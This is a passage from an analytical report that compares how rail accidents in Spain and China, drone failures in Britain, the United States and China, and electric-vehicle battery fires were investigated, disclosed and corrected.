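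The Santiago and Wenzhou crashes suggest that formal independence does not necessarily lead investigators to deeper findings. China's government inquiry into Wenzhou faulted the design of the equipment and a former minister, while Spain's separate commission, CIAF, blamed only the driver for Santiago. Spain's advantage was that CIAF's conclusion was not final. A judge, a European agency, journalists and a victims' association kept the question of responsibility open, although the judge's inquiry took four years to charge the safety chiefs.

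### Adamuz: a broken rail and 47 trains

On 18 January 2026, the last three cars of a train from Málaga to Madrid left the rails near Adamuz, in southern Spain, and blocked the neighboring track. A Renfe train coming the other way hit them. The accident killed 46 people. The derailed train belonged to Iryo, a competitor of Renfe that is majority-owned by the Italian operator Trenitalia.

In March, CIAF (2026) published data from the trains and signals that show the sequence of events to the second. The first sign of trouble was an electrical disconnection on the Iryo train at 19:43:29. Eight seconds later, the signaling system lost contact with a set of points, probably because the derailed cars had struck them. This time the equipment did fail safe. One second later, the signal on the other track turned red and the protection system applied the Renfe train's emergency brakes. The train had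 slowed only from 216 km/h to 204 km/h when its recorder stopped at 19:43:44.

The cause lay in the track. Police inspectors found a complete fracture at a weld between a rail made in 1989 and one made in 2023 (Barbotta, 2026, *Adamuz train crash*). Within five days of the accident, CIAF (2026) had proposed that the rail was already broken when the Iryo train reached it. Its investigators found notches in the right-hand wheels of the cars that had stayed on the track, and similar notches on three trains that had passed earlier that day. They attributed the notches to wheels hitting a small step, which formed when the rail before the break sank under a wheel's weight while the rail after it stayed up. In most of the cars, only the first of each pair of axles had notches, because the second followed about three hundredths of a second later, before the rail could spring back.

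Sáiz-Pardo (2026) reported in *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* that by November, investigators had found evidence that the rail had been broken for about 22 hours and that 47 trains had run over it. A broken rail can interrupt a track circuit, the technology that failed at Wenzhou, so the circuit here might have given a warning. At 21:47 the night before the crash, the circuit's voltage dropped from 2.182 to 1.540 volts and stayed there, but Adif's alarm would sound only if it fell to 0.78 volts. According to the police, Adif's rules called for an alarm after a drop like the one that night, but the company did not apply them to high-speed lines.

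Nobody able to stop the trains learned of the voltage reading, so it does not count as detection here. Adif's figures suggest that this was a common problem. Of the 44 broken rails Adif recorded on the high-speed network from 2017, track monitoring systems caught 18, infrastructure workers 17 and train drivers nine. People therefore found 59 percent of the breaks, which supports Hayek's view that those on the spot know things that a central system misses.

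#### Two inquiries with the same evidence

Under Spanish law, CIAF could investigate the accident's causes but not assign blame. A judge in the nearby town of Montoro ran a separate criminal inquiry with help from three court-appointed experts and the Guardia Civil, a national police force.

Both inquiries needed the same rail and data recorders. Investigators removed the recorders on 20 January but did not download the main data until 5 March, with a court official, police officers and staff from several companies present. The police received two copies and CIAF kept the third. Laboratory tests on the broken rail were not due to start until September or October and were expected to take up to six months. Sharing evidence with a court probably caused some of this delay, though CIAF said nobody had obstructed its work at the site.

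Parallel inquiries have the advantage that no single body controls which findings become public. Europa Press' *Los peritos judiciales apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura de carril* (2026) reported that on 25 November the court's experts named the broken weld as the most probable cause. They also pointed to a 6.4-millimeter dip in the track, which according to Euronews' *Una soldadura defectuosa y un desnivel de 6,4 milímetros* (2026) had been on record for months before the crash. The experts stressed that some test results were still missing.

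Two days later, RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026) reported that the Guardia Civil had told the judge that Adif had received warnings, that the track had an abnormal number of defects, and that the weld broke the rules. The train drivers' union had complained to Adif about worn track in August 2025, including on the stretch where the accident happened. The police findings are part of an open case, and a court may yet reject them. They still suggest that Adif's problem was less a lack of information than a failure to act on it.

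People who give evidence against Adif may also feel at risk. A railway specialist who told the judge that the company had installed defective ballast, the stone bed under the track, asked for protected-witness status.

The weld was repaired, and trains returned to the line on 17 February, 30 days after the crash that killed 46 people. In a 21-page report to the judge that November, the technical investigators warned that the network's track circuits still could not be relied on to detect a similar break. The same weakness had let 47 trains run over the broken rail. The investigators added that the railway had known about it and had not found a solution that guaranteed detection.

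### A new investigator and another collision

By then CIAF no longer existed. Spain had decided to replace it in August 2024, well before Adamuz, with a single authority for rail, sea and air accidents known as AITAT. The official gazette published the founding law as BOE's *Ley 2/2024, de 1 de agosto* (2024), and much of it addresses the weaknesses that Santiago had exposed:

- The cabinet appoints the president only with the agreement of a committee of Congress, which can also veto board members. Under the old system, Congress could do little more than veto the president of the rail and air commissions.
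- The authority receives a share of certain safety fees, so it does not depend entirely on the government's annual budget.
- Board members work full time, and for two years after leaving they cannot do related work in the private sector.
- Investigators keep witnesses' statements and identities confidential, but must hand them over if a criminal court or prosecutor asks.

The last rule protects a witness much less than NASA protects a pilot, because NASA removes the pilot's name from the file. If a signaler admits a mistake to AITAT, the statement may later be used in court.

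The government was slow to put the law into practice. The Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of parliament, did not hear the candidate for president until 26 May 2026. The cabinet appointed a board member on 7 July by *Real Decreto 574/2026, de 7 de julio* (BOE, 2026), and a week later it accepted another member's resignation.

AITAT's first major test came on 28 October, when a Renfe train struck an Iryo train from behind near Urda, south of Madrid, at 8:53 in the morning, killing 69 people. The accident had a lot in common with Wenzhou. The automatic protection system had failed at 8:31, and trains were running on the simpler lineside signals while controllers and drivers exchanged written messages. The Iryo train was standing at a signal when the Renfe train reached it (Bustos, 2026, *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*).

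*Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reported that at least one driver, on another train, noticed something was wrong and refused an incorrect instruction to run at normal speed. At both Wenzhou and Urda, the danger came after the automatic system had stopped protecting the trains and tired or busy people had to replace it by radio or message. AITAT could usefully ask whether anyone at Adif had studied the Chinese report.

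The new authority published its first findings the day after the crash and warned that they were provisional. It had about half of its planned staff at the time, and its offices were still inside the transport ministry, according to El Español's *Bajo la sombra de Transportes y con la plantilla a la mitad* (2026). El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) reported that on 2 December the rail branch was still short-staffed and using aviation and maritime technicians at Urda. Even if a law makes investigators harder to pressure, they still need enough engineers to do the work.

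### The crashes compared

| Measure | Wenzhou, 2011 | Adamuz, 2026 | Urda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 | 46 | 69 |
| Signs of the fault before the crash | Technician found three of four faulty signals | Voltage fell 22 hours earlier, without an alarm | Staff knew of the signaling failure for 22 minutes |
| First technical findings made public | After 5 days, by the signal institute | After 5 days, by CIAF | After 1 day, by AITAT |
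| Fullest official account | Final report after 158 days | Interim report after 311 days | Inquiry still open |
| Correction | Safety checks and lower speeds across the network within weeks; reach of the equipment repair unclear | Line reopened after 30 days; rail breaks could still go undetected after 311 | Line still closed after 35 days |
| Who investigated | Central government team | CIAF, then AITAT; judge and police in parallel | AITAT |

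China responded faster and more widely, and its record since Wenzhou is much better than Spain's. Spain did better on disclosure, especially in the detail it published. Neither result is much evidence about private competition. The Spanish state owns the track and the largest train operator. Iryo's arrival gave passengers a choice of train companies, but Adif was still responsible for the track and its alarms, which were what failed at Adamuz.

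Openness also did less to get problems corrected than its supporters might expect. Journalists, police and investigators can show that an alarm is set too low, but Adif has to change the setting. China's central authorities could order changes across the network themselves.

Publication matters more for railways elsewhere. Engineers in other countries can use the voltages from Adamuz to check whether their own alarms would have detected the same drop. The public account of Wenzhou identifies the faulty unit and describes the sequence of events, but does not explain how widely the fault had spread or how the repair worked.

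## How are drone failures found and fixed?

A drone can fail and fall on someone, or a pilot can fly a working drone into the path of an airliner. Manufacturers mostly have to fix the failures, using evidence from batteries and flight logs. To prevent dangerous flying, the authorities mainly need to know who is flying and where. China's most visible measures concern dangerous flying, while much of the detailed public evidence on drones that failed, including Chinese-made ones, comes from Britain and the United States.

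### Who has to report what

China's State Council and Central Military Commission issued the country's basic drone rules in a 2023 flight regulation, which took effect in January 2024. The Ministry of Transport's operating rules add duties for manufacturers of drones above 25 kilograms. In the United States, the duties come mainly from the FAA's small-drone rules (Part 107) and the notification rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

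| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, after an accident | Tells the air traffic authority within 24 hours of landing if an abnormal flight caused a safety problem | Tells the FAA within 10 days of a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other property; tells the NTSB at once of a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to a drone with airworthiness approval |
| Manufacturer, after finding a defect | Up to 25 kg: stops sales, recalls the product and warns users. Above 25 kg: reports to the aviation authority within 48 hours of confirming the fault | Reports dangerous faults to the FAA if it holds a design certificate, which most small drones lack |
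| Dangerous flying | Anyone may report it to the police or aviation authorities; most drones also send their identity to a central platform | Pilots and the public report sightings to the FAA |
| What the public can see | Application procedures, contacts and ways to report violations | NTSB investigation reports, FAA preliminary notices and lists of sightings |

The Chinese deadline for operators is much shorter than the FAA's 10 days, although American operators must tell the NTSB about the most serious accidents immediately. China's reporting threshold may also be lower, but the regulation does not define a "safety problem", so it is unclear which events count. The American thresholds are clear but leave a large gap. If a small drone falls into an empty street and destroys only itself, the pilot usually does not have to report it, but can do so confidentially to NASA.

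China also requires makers of larger drones to give users of a model the details of any approved safety change to it. Rival manufacturers have no right to this information, even if their drones have the same fault.

### Batteries that showed too much charge

On 4 September 2018, a DJI Matrice 210 was flying for an emergency service over Tilbury Docks, east of London, when its motors stopped. The six-kilogram drone fell 20 meters onto a road. It hurt no one, because the crew had cordoned off the area. The pilot reported the crash to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Britain's independent investigator, which heard of three similar crashes between July and October.

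AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019) describes a drone whose recorded battery charge did not match its recorded voltage. At takeoff, both batteries showed a charge of 100 percent but had only 22.5 volts, when a full battery has 26.3. Nine seconds before the flight ended, they still showed 77 percent at about 18 volts.

The battery's software estimates the charge by adding up the current that flows in and out. A stored battery can generate a tiny voltage that the software wrongly counts as incoming current. After the battery has been stored for a long time, the displayed charge may be far above the real one, and the charger then stops too early. The software could correct for this "ghost" current, but the battery supplier's default setting turned the correction off. DJI knew about the setting but didn't change it because it expected the ghost current to be negligible.

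DJI's first fix, a software update in August 2018, was supposed to turn the correction on. It did not work on some batteries, and the batteries that failed at Tilbury already had the update. The company began a full investigation in October. On 26 October the British regulator issued a safety notice that suspended some of the permissions for riskier flights. Five days later, DJI told its customers to fly with caution. Singapore's regulator, CAAS, passed the warning on in *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft using DJI Battery TB50 and TB55* (2018), and Australia's regulator issued its own bulletin. DJI released a working fix on 16 November, three weeks after the British notice. The company also gave the drone a second way to estimate the battery's charge, so that the drone would fly home or land if the two estimates differed by more than 10 percent.

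The repair was harder to distribute than an over-the-air update to a car. Owners had to put each set of batteries into the drone and update each set separately, but the manual did not mention that batteries had their own software. One of DJI's two control apps could not display the battery software's version. The British regulator partly made up for this by setting stricter flight limits for drones without the updates.

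Pilots noticed the failures, a national regulator warned every British user, and the manufacturer found the cause. Each had information or authority that the others lacked. The AAIB's analysis confirmed that the voltage was too low, but DJI explained the ghost current. DJI sells worldwide, so British reports probably also protected Chinese owners. It is not publicly known whether Chinese pilots had already reported the same fault to DJI or to their own authorities.

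The AAIB published its account in November 2019, a year after the repair. That was late for Matrice owners, but the investigators had identified the exact setting in the supplier's software, so any other manufacturer that used the software could check it.

The investigators had less success with the next group of failures. Seven more Matrice 210s fell in Britain between 14 January and 18 March 2019, none because of the ghost current. Some had faulty motors or motor controllers. The regulator advised owners in March not to fly over people, then dropped the advice in May after reports stopped, although DJI had found no common cause.

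### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 drone weighs about 83 pounds (38 kilograms), so it could do much more harm than a Matrice if it fell on someone. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 cut power to its propellers 217 feet above a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, false readings from the drones' laser height sensors caused the software to register a landing. The MK30 lacked the metal prongs that an earlier model used to physically confirm a landing.

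The NTSB found that the probable cause was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that rain had confused the sensors, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause also doesn't mention the missing prongs. A rival designing a delivery drone would want to know whether these backup prongs would have prevented the crashes, since a drone can survive a software error more easily if a separate switch can contradict it.

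Amazon paused commercial drone deliveries from January to April 2025. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" and that it was dealing with dust, which had interfered with the altitude sensors in Arizona. The FAA approved its software changes on 12 March. Amazon declined to explain how it had solved the sensor problem, according to DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025). The company fixed its own fleet, but competitors learned little about the repair.

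#### A crane between two inspections

The next major failure involved an obstacle. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent archive's copy of the official record, gives the timeline for 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona:

1. At about 6:58 a.m., Amazon's ground crew looked for obstacles from a rooftop and found none. The next check was due around midday.
2. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers raised a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the drone base. It reached roughly 197 feet, and the drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet.
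3. At 9:49, by the crane operator's account, a drone hit the crane.
4. At 9:56, a second drone left the base.
5. At about 9:58, the second drone hit the crane while the operator was examining the damage from the first.

If the operator's time is right, Amazon launched the second drone about seven minutes after the first crashed. The twice-daily check could not have detected a crane that arrived between checks. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, saw signs of a "systemic problem". DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reported that Amazon restarted deliveries that week, long before investigators could have established a cause.

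#### Two cable strikes a year apart

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone rising from a backyard in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable. It made a controlled landing with damaged propellers, and Amazon itself reported the incident. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed the incident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

A year and two days later, an MK30 that had just delivered shampoo in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fiber-optic cable while climbing. This one crashed onto a neighbor's garage and became tangled in power lines. No one was injured. The customer said his home is now on a no-drone list (Gil, 2026, *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). Protecting other customers who have cables overhead requires drones that are better at detecting them.

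The Waco strike was a near miss that Amazon could learn from with little harm done. The Michigan crash suggests that Amazon had not fully solved the problem, but a second strike doesn't show that it ignored the first. Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, so even a large reduction in risk could leave an occasional crash. Amazon has not published the number of cable strikes and near misses per flight before and after Waco, which outsiders would need to judge how well the correction worked.

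#### Whether competitors learned anything

The NTSB investigates some drone failures in which nobody is hurt. Its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers another MK30 crash at Pendleton, which happened during a test in February 2025. Employees had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flown a second drone overhead. The report is public, so staff at Wing and Zipline, which deliver for Walmart, can read it.

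There is less evidence that they changed anything as a result. The clearest sign that the lessons spread is that the pilots' association cited the crane collisions in its comments on Part 108, the FAA's proposed rule for expanded commercial drone flights. The rule was still pending in November 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026). If the final version required operators to check for new obstacles before each flight, or to stop launches when a drone disappeared, the whole industry would have learned from the Tolleson crashes.

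### From Chengdu to automatic locks

China's main response to dangerous flying began after drones repeatedly appeared near the flight paths of Chengdu's airport, in the southwest, in April 2017. On 21 April alone, four drones forced 58 flights to divert and delayed more than 10,000 passengers, according to China Daily's *无人机实名注册(wúrénjī shímíng zhùcè)* (2017). Sources cited in Caixin Global's *High-Flying Drone Industry Faces Getting Wings Clipped* (2017) said that Vice Premier Ma Kai announced internally in early May that drone safety would be a national priority.

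On 16 May, 25 days after the worst disruption, the aviation authority announced that owners of drones weighing 250 grams or more would have to register under their real names from 1 June. It also planned protective zones around 155 airports and more use of electronic fences, according to China Daily's *Drone owners must register real names* (2017). Sichuan, the province that includes Chengdu, issued its own safety rules that August, and several other provinces and cities followed.

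The United States had required hobbyists to register drones above the same weight since December 2015. But three days after the Chinese announcement, a federal appeals court struck down that requirement because Congress had barred the FAA from regulating model aircraft. Congress restored it in December 2017. Courts can correct an agency that exceeds its powers, but this correction left a safety rule out of force for months.

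Registration by itself does little to stop a reckless pilot, though it helps the police find the owner if they can identify the drone. China's later rules apply before takeoff: since January 2024, manufacturers have had to build drones that owners cannot activate without registering. DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024) warns developers that newly bought drones without registration data will not take off normally in mainland China. A mandatory national standard on registration and activation took effect on 1 May 2026.

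The 2024 regulation also restricted all airspace above 120 meters and the areas around airports, railways, power stations and many other sites. Pilots need approval to fly there. Small drones can fly elsewhere without an application unless they drop packages, so delivery companies must normally apply by noon the day before or get a long-term permit. Cities have added their own restrictions. Beijing made its whole territory controlled airspace in August 2025 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'*, 2025), and Shanghai introduced new flight-safety measures in March 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *City unveils rules to regulate UAV flight*, 2026).

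#### What the monitoring has produced

All but the smallest drones must send identifying information to a national platform during flight, and government agencies use the platform to share data on production, registration and use. An agency might notice from this data that one model stops transmitting mid-flight unusually often in cold weather.

Tighter control is the only result outsiders can clearly see. The regulation requires the platform to publish procedures and contact details, but not accident reports or failure rates. China's general aviation rules list sharing safety information as one of their aims, so officials and companies may share lessons privately, and a manufacturer could have fixed a serious fault this way without any public record.

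Without public data, nobody outside the system can say whether drones fail more often in China than in the United States, whether the platform has ever revealed a defect, or how many operators meet the 24-hour deadline. It is also unclear how much registration reduced airport disruptions, because fewer news reports of them after 2017 could reflect safer flying, better electronic fences, or less coverage.

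### A collision over Los Angeles

In 2013, DJI voluntarily introduced a system that kept its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025, it replaced the American no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had done in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. DJI (2025) argued that the pilot is responsible for a flight and that remote identification now makes enforcement much easier. Under the American version of remote identification, a drone broadcasts its identity, its position and its pilot's position to nearby receivers. Unlike most drones in China, it does not have to report to a central platform.

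Four days before the change, a drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole of about three by six inches in its wing. The plane landed safely with its two crew members but had to stop fighting the fire. The drone's pilot, Peter Akemann, had launched it from a parking structure to look at the fire damage and lost sight of it after flying it at least 2,500 meters, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

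DJI had not yet removed its flight blocks when the collision happened, so their removal did not cause it. The FAA had temporarily banned drones from the area. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes the trade site DroneXL as saying that a drone needs an internet connection before takeoff to load a new restriction. Hunterbrook has ties to an investment fund, but the technical point is plausible. If Akemann's drone had not loaded the temporary ban, DJI's blocks would not have stopped him from flying there.

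Remote identification might not have helped either. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs 249 grams with its standard battery. In the United States, recreational drones under 250 grams need neither registration nor remote identification. China's 2017 rule had almost the same exemption, but its 2024 regulation requires owners to register drones of every size.

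Akemann's punishment was much more severe than a routine fine in China. He received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention, and about $156,000 in fines and restitution, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025). In China, flying a small drone in controlled airspace without approval normally brings a fine of up to 500 yuan (about $70), though serious cases can lead to confiscation or prosecution. Akemann's sentence may deter other pilots, but DJI still went ahead with removing its American blocks, while continuing to restrict unregistered drones in China, where the law required it.

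## How were electric-vehicle battery fires traced and corrected?

Investigators of the Tilbury drone crash had a log of the battery's voltage, but a car battery fire often destroys the battery's records. If one cell in an electric car's battery pack overheats, the chemical reactions inside it release more heat, which speeds up the reactions. This is called thermal runaway, and it can start with a short circuit inside the cell, an impact, high temperatures or overcharging. The heat then sets off the same process in neighboring cells until the whole pack, and sometimes the whole car, is burning (*Thermal Insulation and Fireproof Aerogel Composites for Automotive Batteries*).

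On 1 August 2024, a Mercedes EQE that had been parked for almost three days caught fire in an underground garage in Incheon, South Korea. The fire destroyed 87 cars and scorched 783. According to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon Benz Electric Vehicle Fire Cause Remains Unidentified*, police spent four months on the case and took part in three joint forensic examinations. The forensic service suggested two possible causes, damage to the underside of the battery pack or an insulation failure inside it. It could not determine which because the fire had destroyed the battery management system, the computer that monitors the cells, and its data. Police sought no charges against Mercedes, only against four people responsible for the building, including a night worker who had switched off the sprinklers.

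Investigators of such fires therefore depend on data that left the car beforehand and on similar cars that have not burned.

### China's live vehicle data

China has built a national system for collecting this data. Under the standard *GB/T 32960.1-2016*, a terminal in the car sends readings to the manufacturer's platform, which must monitor faults and raise alarms according to their severity. The manufacturer passes data to a public platform, which supplies information to the agencies that oversee vehicles and product quality. More than 90 percent of the country's new energy vehicles are connected, according to a fire-safety guide from Shanghai's emergency management bureau, and owners receive an alert if a reading is abnormal.

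Many fires start in parked cars, so the revised standard, *GB/T 32960.4-2025* (2025), includes a test of whether the car keeps reporting battery data after the driver switches it off. For the first hour, the car must check the battery at least once a second. Another standard, which took effect on 1 December 2025, requires a car to automatically send complete data for the 30 seconds before and after an accident, including speed, pedal position and battery temperature. Manufacturers must also report a fire within two days and try to leave the wreck as it was.

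China Consumer News's *新风险防控体系落地,新能源车能更安全吗?* (2025) reports that the market regulator applied its new forensic methods to 48 fires. By combining vehicle data with laboratory tests, it completed nine defect findings, which led manufacturers to recall 188,000 cars. Its online warnings and follow-up inspections identified 103 cars at high risk of fire. The regulator also runs a cloud platform that covers 710,000 cars from five manufacturers, a small part of the national fleet.

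None of these figures shows how many fires came without a warning or how many warnings were false. Both numbers matter because fires are rare. Zhu Xichan, a vehicle-safety researcher at Tongji University, puts the probability of an electric car catching fire below 0.005 percent, about the same as for a gasoline car. Suppose 50 cars in a million catch fire in a year, and a warning system flags 45 of them but also flags one in every thousand sound cars. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 4 percent of its warnings would be right. Dealers who inspected many sound cars for each dangerous one might stop taking the warnings seriously.

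Better sensors and software may give earlier warning of battery fires. *Multi-model collaborative early warning for battery systems with integrated fiber optic sensors* describes a method that detected thermal runaway from local overheating more than 700 seconds before a conventional voltage trigger would have. For overcharging, the lead was about 167 seconds. The method raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on laboratory modules and recorded vehicle data, not on a fleet of millions.

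### Recalls by NIO and Li Auto

Chinese officials also order manufacturers to look for hazards themselves. On 17 June 2019, the industry ministry gave electric-car makers until the end of October to inspect their vehicles and report in writing. Any company that skipped the inspection or concealed a hazard could lose the approval to sell its models, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). In the reporting model, this threat increases what a company can lose by concealing a hazard, but not what it can lose by reporting one honestly.

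Ten days later, the young carmaker NIO recalled 4,803 of its ES8 sport utility vehicles. At least three had burned since April, in Xi'an, Shanghai and Wuhan. NIO found that the cover of a battery module could pinch a cable, wear through its insulation and cause a short circuit. It replaced the packs. NIO was already investigating the fires when the ministry issued its order, though the order may have added pressure.

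Li Auto moved faster in 2025. On 23 October, one of its Mega family vans caught fire under the chassis on a Shanghai road and burned down to the frame. Eight days later, the market regulator announced a recall of 11,411 Megas built between 18 February and 27 December 2024. That was nearly half of all Megas delivered, according to *China's Li Auto to Recall Over 11,400 Li Mega MPVs After Fire* (Wu, 2025).

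Li Auto had reviewed the records of its cloud-based warning system and concluded that one batch of coolant did not protect well enough against corrosion, so the aluminum cooling plates for the battery and the front motor controller could leak. Its statement, reposted in Longport's *Li Auto apologizes for the MEGA fire incident*, lists the usual symptoms as warning lights, reduced power and a failure to start, with thermal runaway in extreme cases. Before there was a final technical conclusion about the burned car, the company offered owners new coolant, a new battery pack and a new motor controller. It said that none of its other models used this coolant. It is not publicly known whether any other manufacturer used it.

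By 15 March 2026, Li Auto had replaced the batteries in 11,128 of the cars, or 97.5 percent, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The head of the product line urged the owners of the other 283 to bring them in, warning that the batteries could still be dangerous despite the cloud monitoring.

Few Chinese manufacturers had been this open. China Securities Journal's *新能源汽车起火难题破解进行时* (2025) counted more than 30 fires in 2024 in cars whose brand it could identify, and only a minority of the brands publicly explained the cause. Zeekr, a premium Geely brand, commented on five fires, but in three cases it said only that battery readings such as voltage had been normal. Li Auto may have been more open partly because of publicity. It said the Shanghai fire had drawn significant public attention (Claims Journal, 2025), which made it hard to stay silent.

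### Capacity cuts without a recall

A manufacturer that suspects a battery fault can send an over-the-air update that stops the battery from charging or draining fully, which is much cheaper than replacing packs. Chinese drivers call this "battery locking" when the company does it without telling them. Chen and Zhang give an example in *新能源车OTA“锁电”何解?* in which the upper charge limit drops from 95 to 85 percent and the lower limit rises from 5 to 15. The driver can then use 70 percent of the battery instead of 90, a loss of more than a fifth of the car's range.

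The update can reduce the risk of fire because overcharging and over-discharging are two main triggers of thermal runaway. But Tian Feng, a technology analyst whom Chen and Zhang interviewed, points out that the benefit is close to zero if the cells are already safe in normal use. If the update does make the car much safer, the battery probably had a defect that called for a recall.

Manufacturers have a second motive to limit charging through software updates. Chinese rules require them to replace a battery for free if it loses more than 20 percent of its capacity within eight years or 120,000 kilometers. Shallower charging slows this loss, so fewer batteries qualify. Gasgoo's *Who "Stole" Your EV's Range?* puts the cost of a new battery at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan, or 300 to 500 million yuan for 10,000 cars. An update costs very little by comparison, and owners have trouble proving what it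 did because the manufacturer holds the charging records and battery settings. In the reporting model, such a manufacturer loses a lot by reporting and is unlikely to be caught if it doesn't.

Carmakers have used updates to limit battery charging and power, a practice known as battery locking, for several years. WM Motor, a Chinese start-up, did this to its EX5 after several of the cars caught fire, and the China Consumers Association criticized it. In March 2026, China's national consumer hotline received more than 12,000 complaints about battery locking, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A complaint is weak evidence that a particular car's battery was locked, because cold weather and age also shorten range.

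It is unclear how regulators responded. In May 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV appeared to report that regulators had summoned eight manufacturers over the complaints and were investigating three. All eight denied it (Zhang and Xiao, 2026, *BYD, Tesla, and Six Other Carmakers Deny Report Chinese Authorities Called Them*). CCTV then corrected its report to say that the summonses dated back to 2020 and also concerned sudden acceleration and battery fires. The carmakers' association said it knew of no enforcement action by regulators over battery locking.

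In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told manufacturers not to use software updates to conceal defects or avoid liability. Chen and Zhang describe a joint notice from March 2026 that bans manufacturers from reducing battery capacity without the owner's explicit consent, but neither Gasgoo nor Zhang and Xiao, both writing in May 2026, mention it. Owners still have no legal right to see their car's battery settings or a history of changes to them, so they would struggle to show that a manufacturer had broken either rule.

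### The Chevrolet Bolt

General Motors (GM) also limited how far its customers could charge their cars, but it declared the limit as a recall. The dates below come mainly from two reports that GM had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-701* (2020) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021).

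1. Between 20 July and 26 August 2020, GM received four claims that a Bolt's battery had caused a fire. It opened an investigation and eventually confirmed five battery fires, the earliest from March 2019. It had charging data for four of the cars, and all four batteries had been nearly full.
2. On 9 October, NHTSA opened its own investigation, based on two owners' complaints and several field reports.
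3. On 13 November, GM recalled 50,932 cars and limited their charge to 90 percent. It said it did not yet know the cause.
4. In late April 2021, dealers began testing the batteries, replacing suspect modules and installing software to warn of further problems. GM called this the final remedy.
5. On 2 July, GM learned from a media report that a car with the final remedy had burned. It heard of a second on 13 July, and the next day it told owners to park outdoors after charging.
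6. On 21 July, engineers from GM and its battery supplier, LG, identified the cause. GM recalled the same group of cars two days later to replace the defective modules.
7. On 20 August, after a fire in a Bolt outside that group, GM extended the recall to every Bolt it had built, about 143,000 cars.

The fires occurred only when a cell had two rare manufacturing defects. General Motors (2021) identified these as a torn anode tab, the metal strip that carries current out of one electrode, and a folded separator, the thin film that keeps the electrodes apart. GM had first traced the defective cells to a single Korean plant, but the August fire showed that other plants had also made them.

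GM had designed its "final" remedy before it knew what was wrong, and the remedy failed. The failure was visible because the repair was on record, which let a reporter connect a burned car with the recall. If GM had sent out a silent update, the July fires would have looked like two more unexplained fires. GM's own charging records also helped, much as Li Auto's data did four years later. They pointed to full batteries, and GM had collected them without any national platform.

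General Motors (2021) announced in October that LG had agreed to cover $1.9 billion of the $2.0 billion recall cost. This put most of the cost on the company whose factories had made the defective cells, but it also gives suppliers a strong reason to dispute the cause. NHTSA's *Electric Vehicle Battery Fires* (2022) lists 24 reported fires and no deaths at the close of the investigation. In October 2024, GM recalled another 107 repaired Bolts because their diagnostic software might not have installed properly, according to Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2021* (2024).

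LG also supplied the cells in Hyundai's Kona Electric. Hyundai too began with a software update, in 2020, and started replacing batteries in 2021. It blamed a folded anode tab in cells from LG's factory in Nanjing, China, but LG denied that its batteries were at fault. InsideEVs reported that when rumors spread of a problem with the Kona's separators, GM quickly ruled out the same problem in the Bolt. The rumors were wrong about the Kona, but a folded separator later turned out to be one of the Bolt's two defects. Although GM and Hyundai shared a supplier, there is little public sign that either learned much from the other's fires.

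### South Korea names the suppliers

Bolt owners could read in a public filing which factory had made their cells, but most buyers of electric cars could not learn who supplied the battery because carmakers around the world usually kept this confidential. On 6 September 2024, 36 days after the Incheon fire, South Korea announced that it would require carmakers to disclose their battery suppliers, according to Bloomberg's *South Korea Mandates Disclosure of EV Battery Makers After Fire* (2024). The government also brought forward trials of a battery certification system and planned to give every battery an identification number on the car's registration record. These numbers could make recalls much more precise by letting officials find every car with a battery from a suspect batch.

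The disclosure rules took longer to work out. In March 2026, the transport ministry proposed expanding the required information from six items to ten. The additions included the battery's manufacturer, country of origin and production date, according to IANS's *S. Korea proposes revision disclosing EV battery manufacturer, country of origin*. Star News Korea (2026) reported that the maximum fine for withholding the information would rise from 500,000 won to 10 million won (about $7,000).

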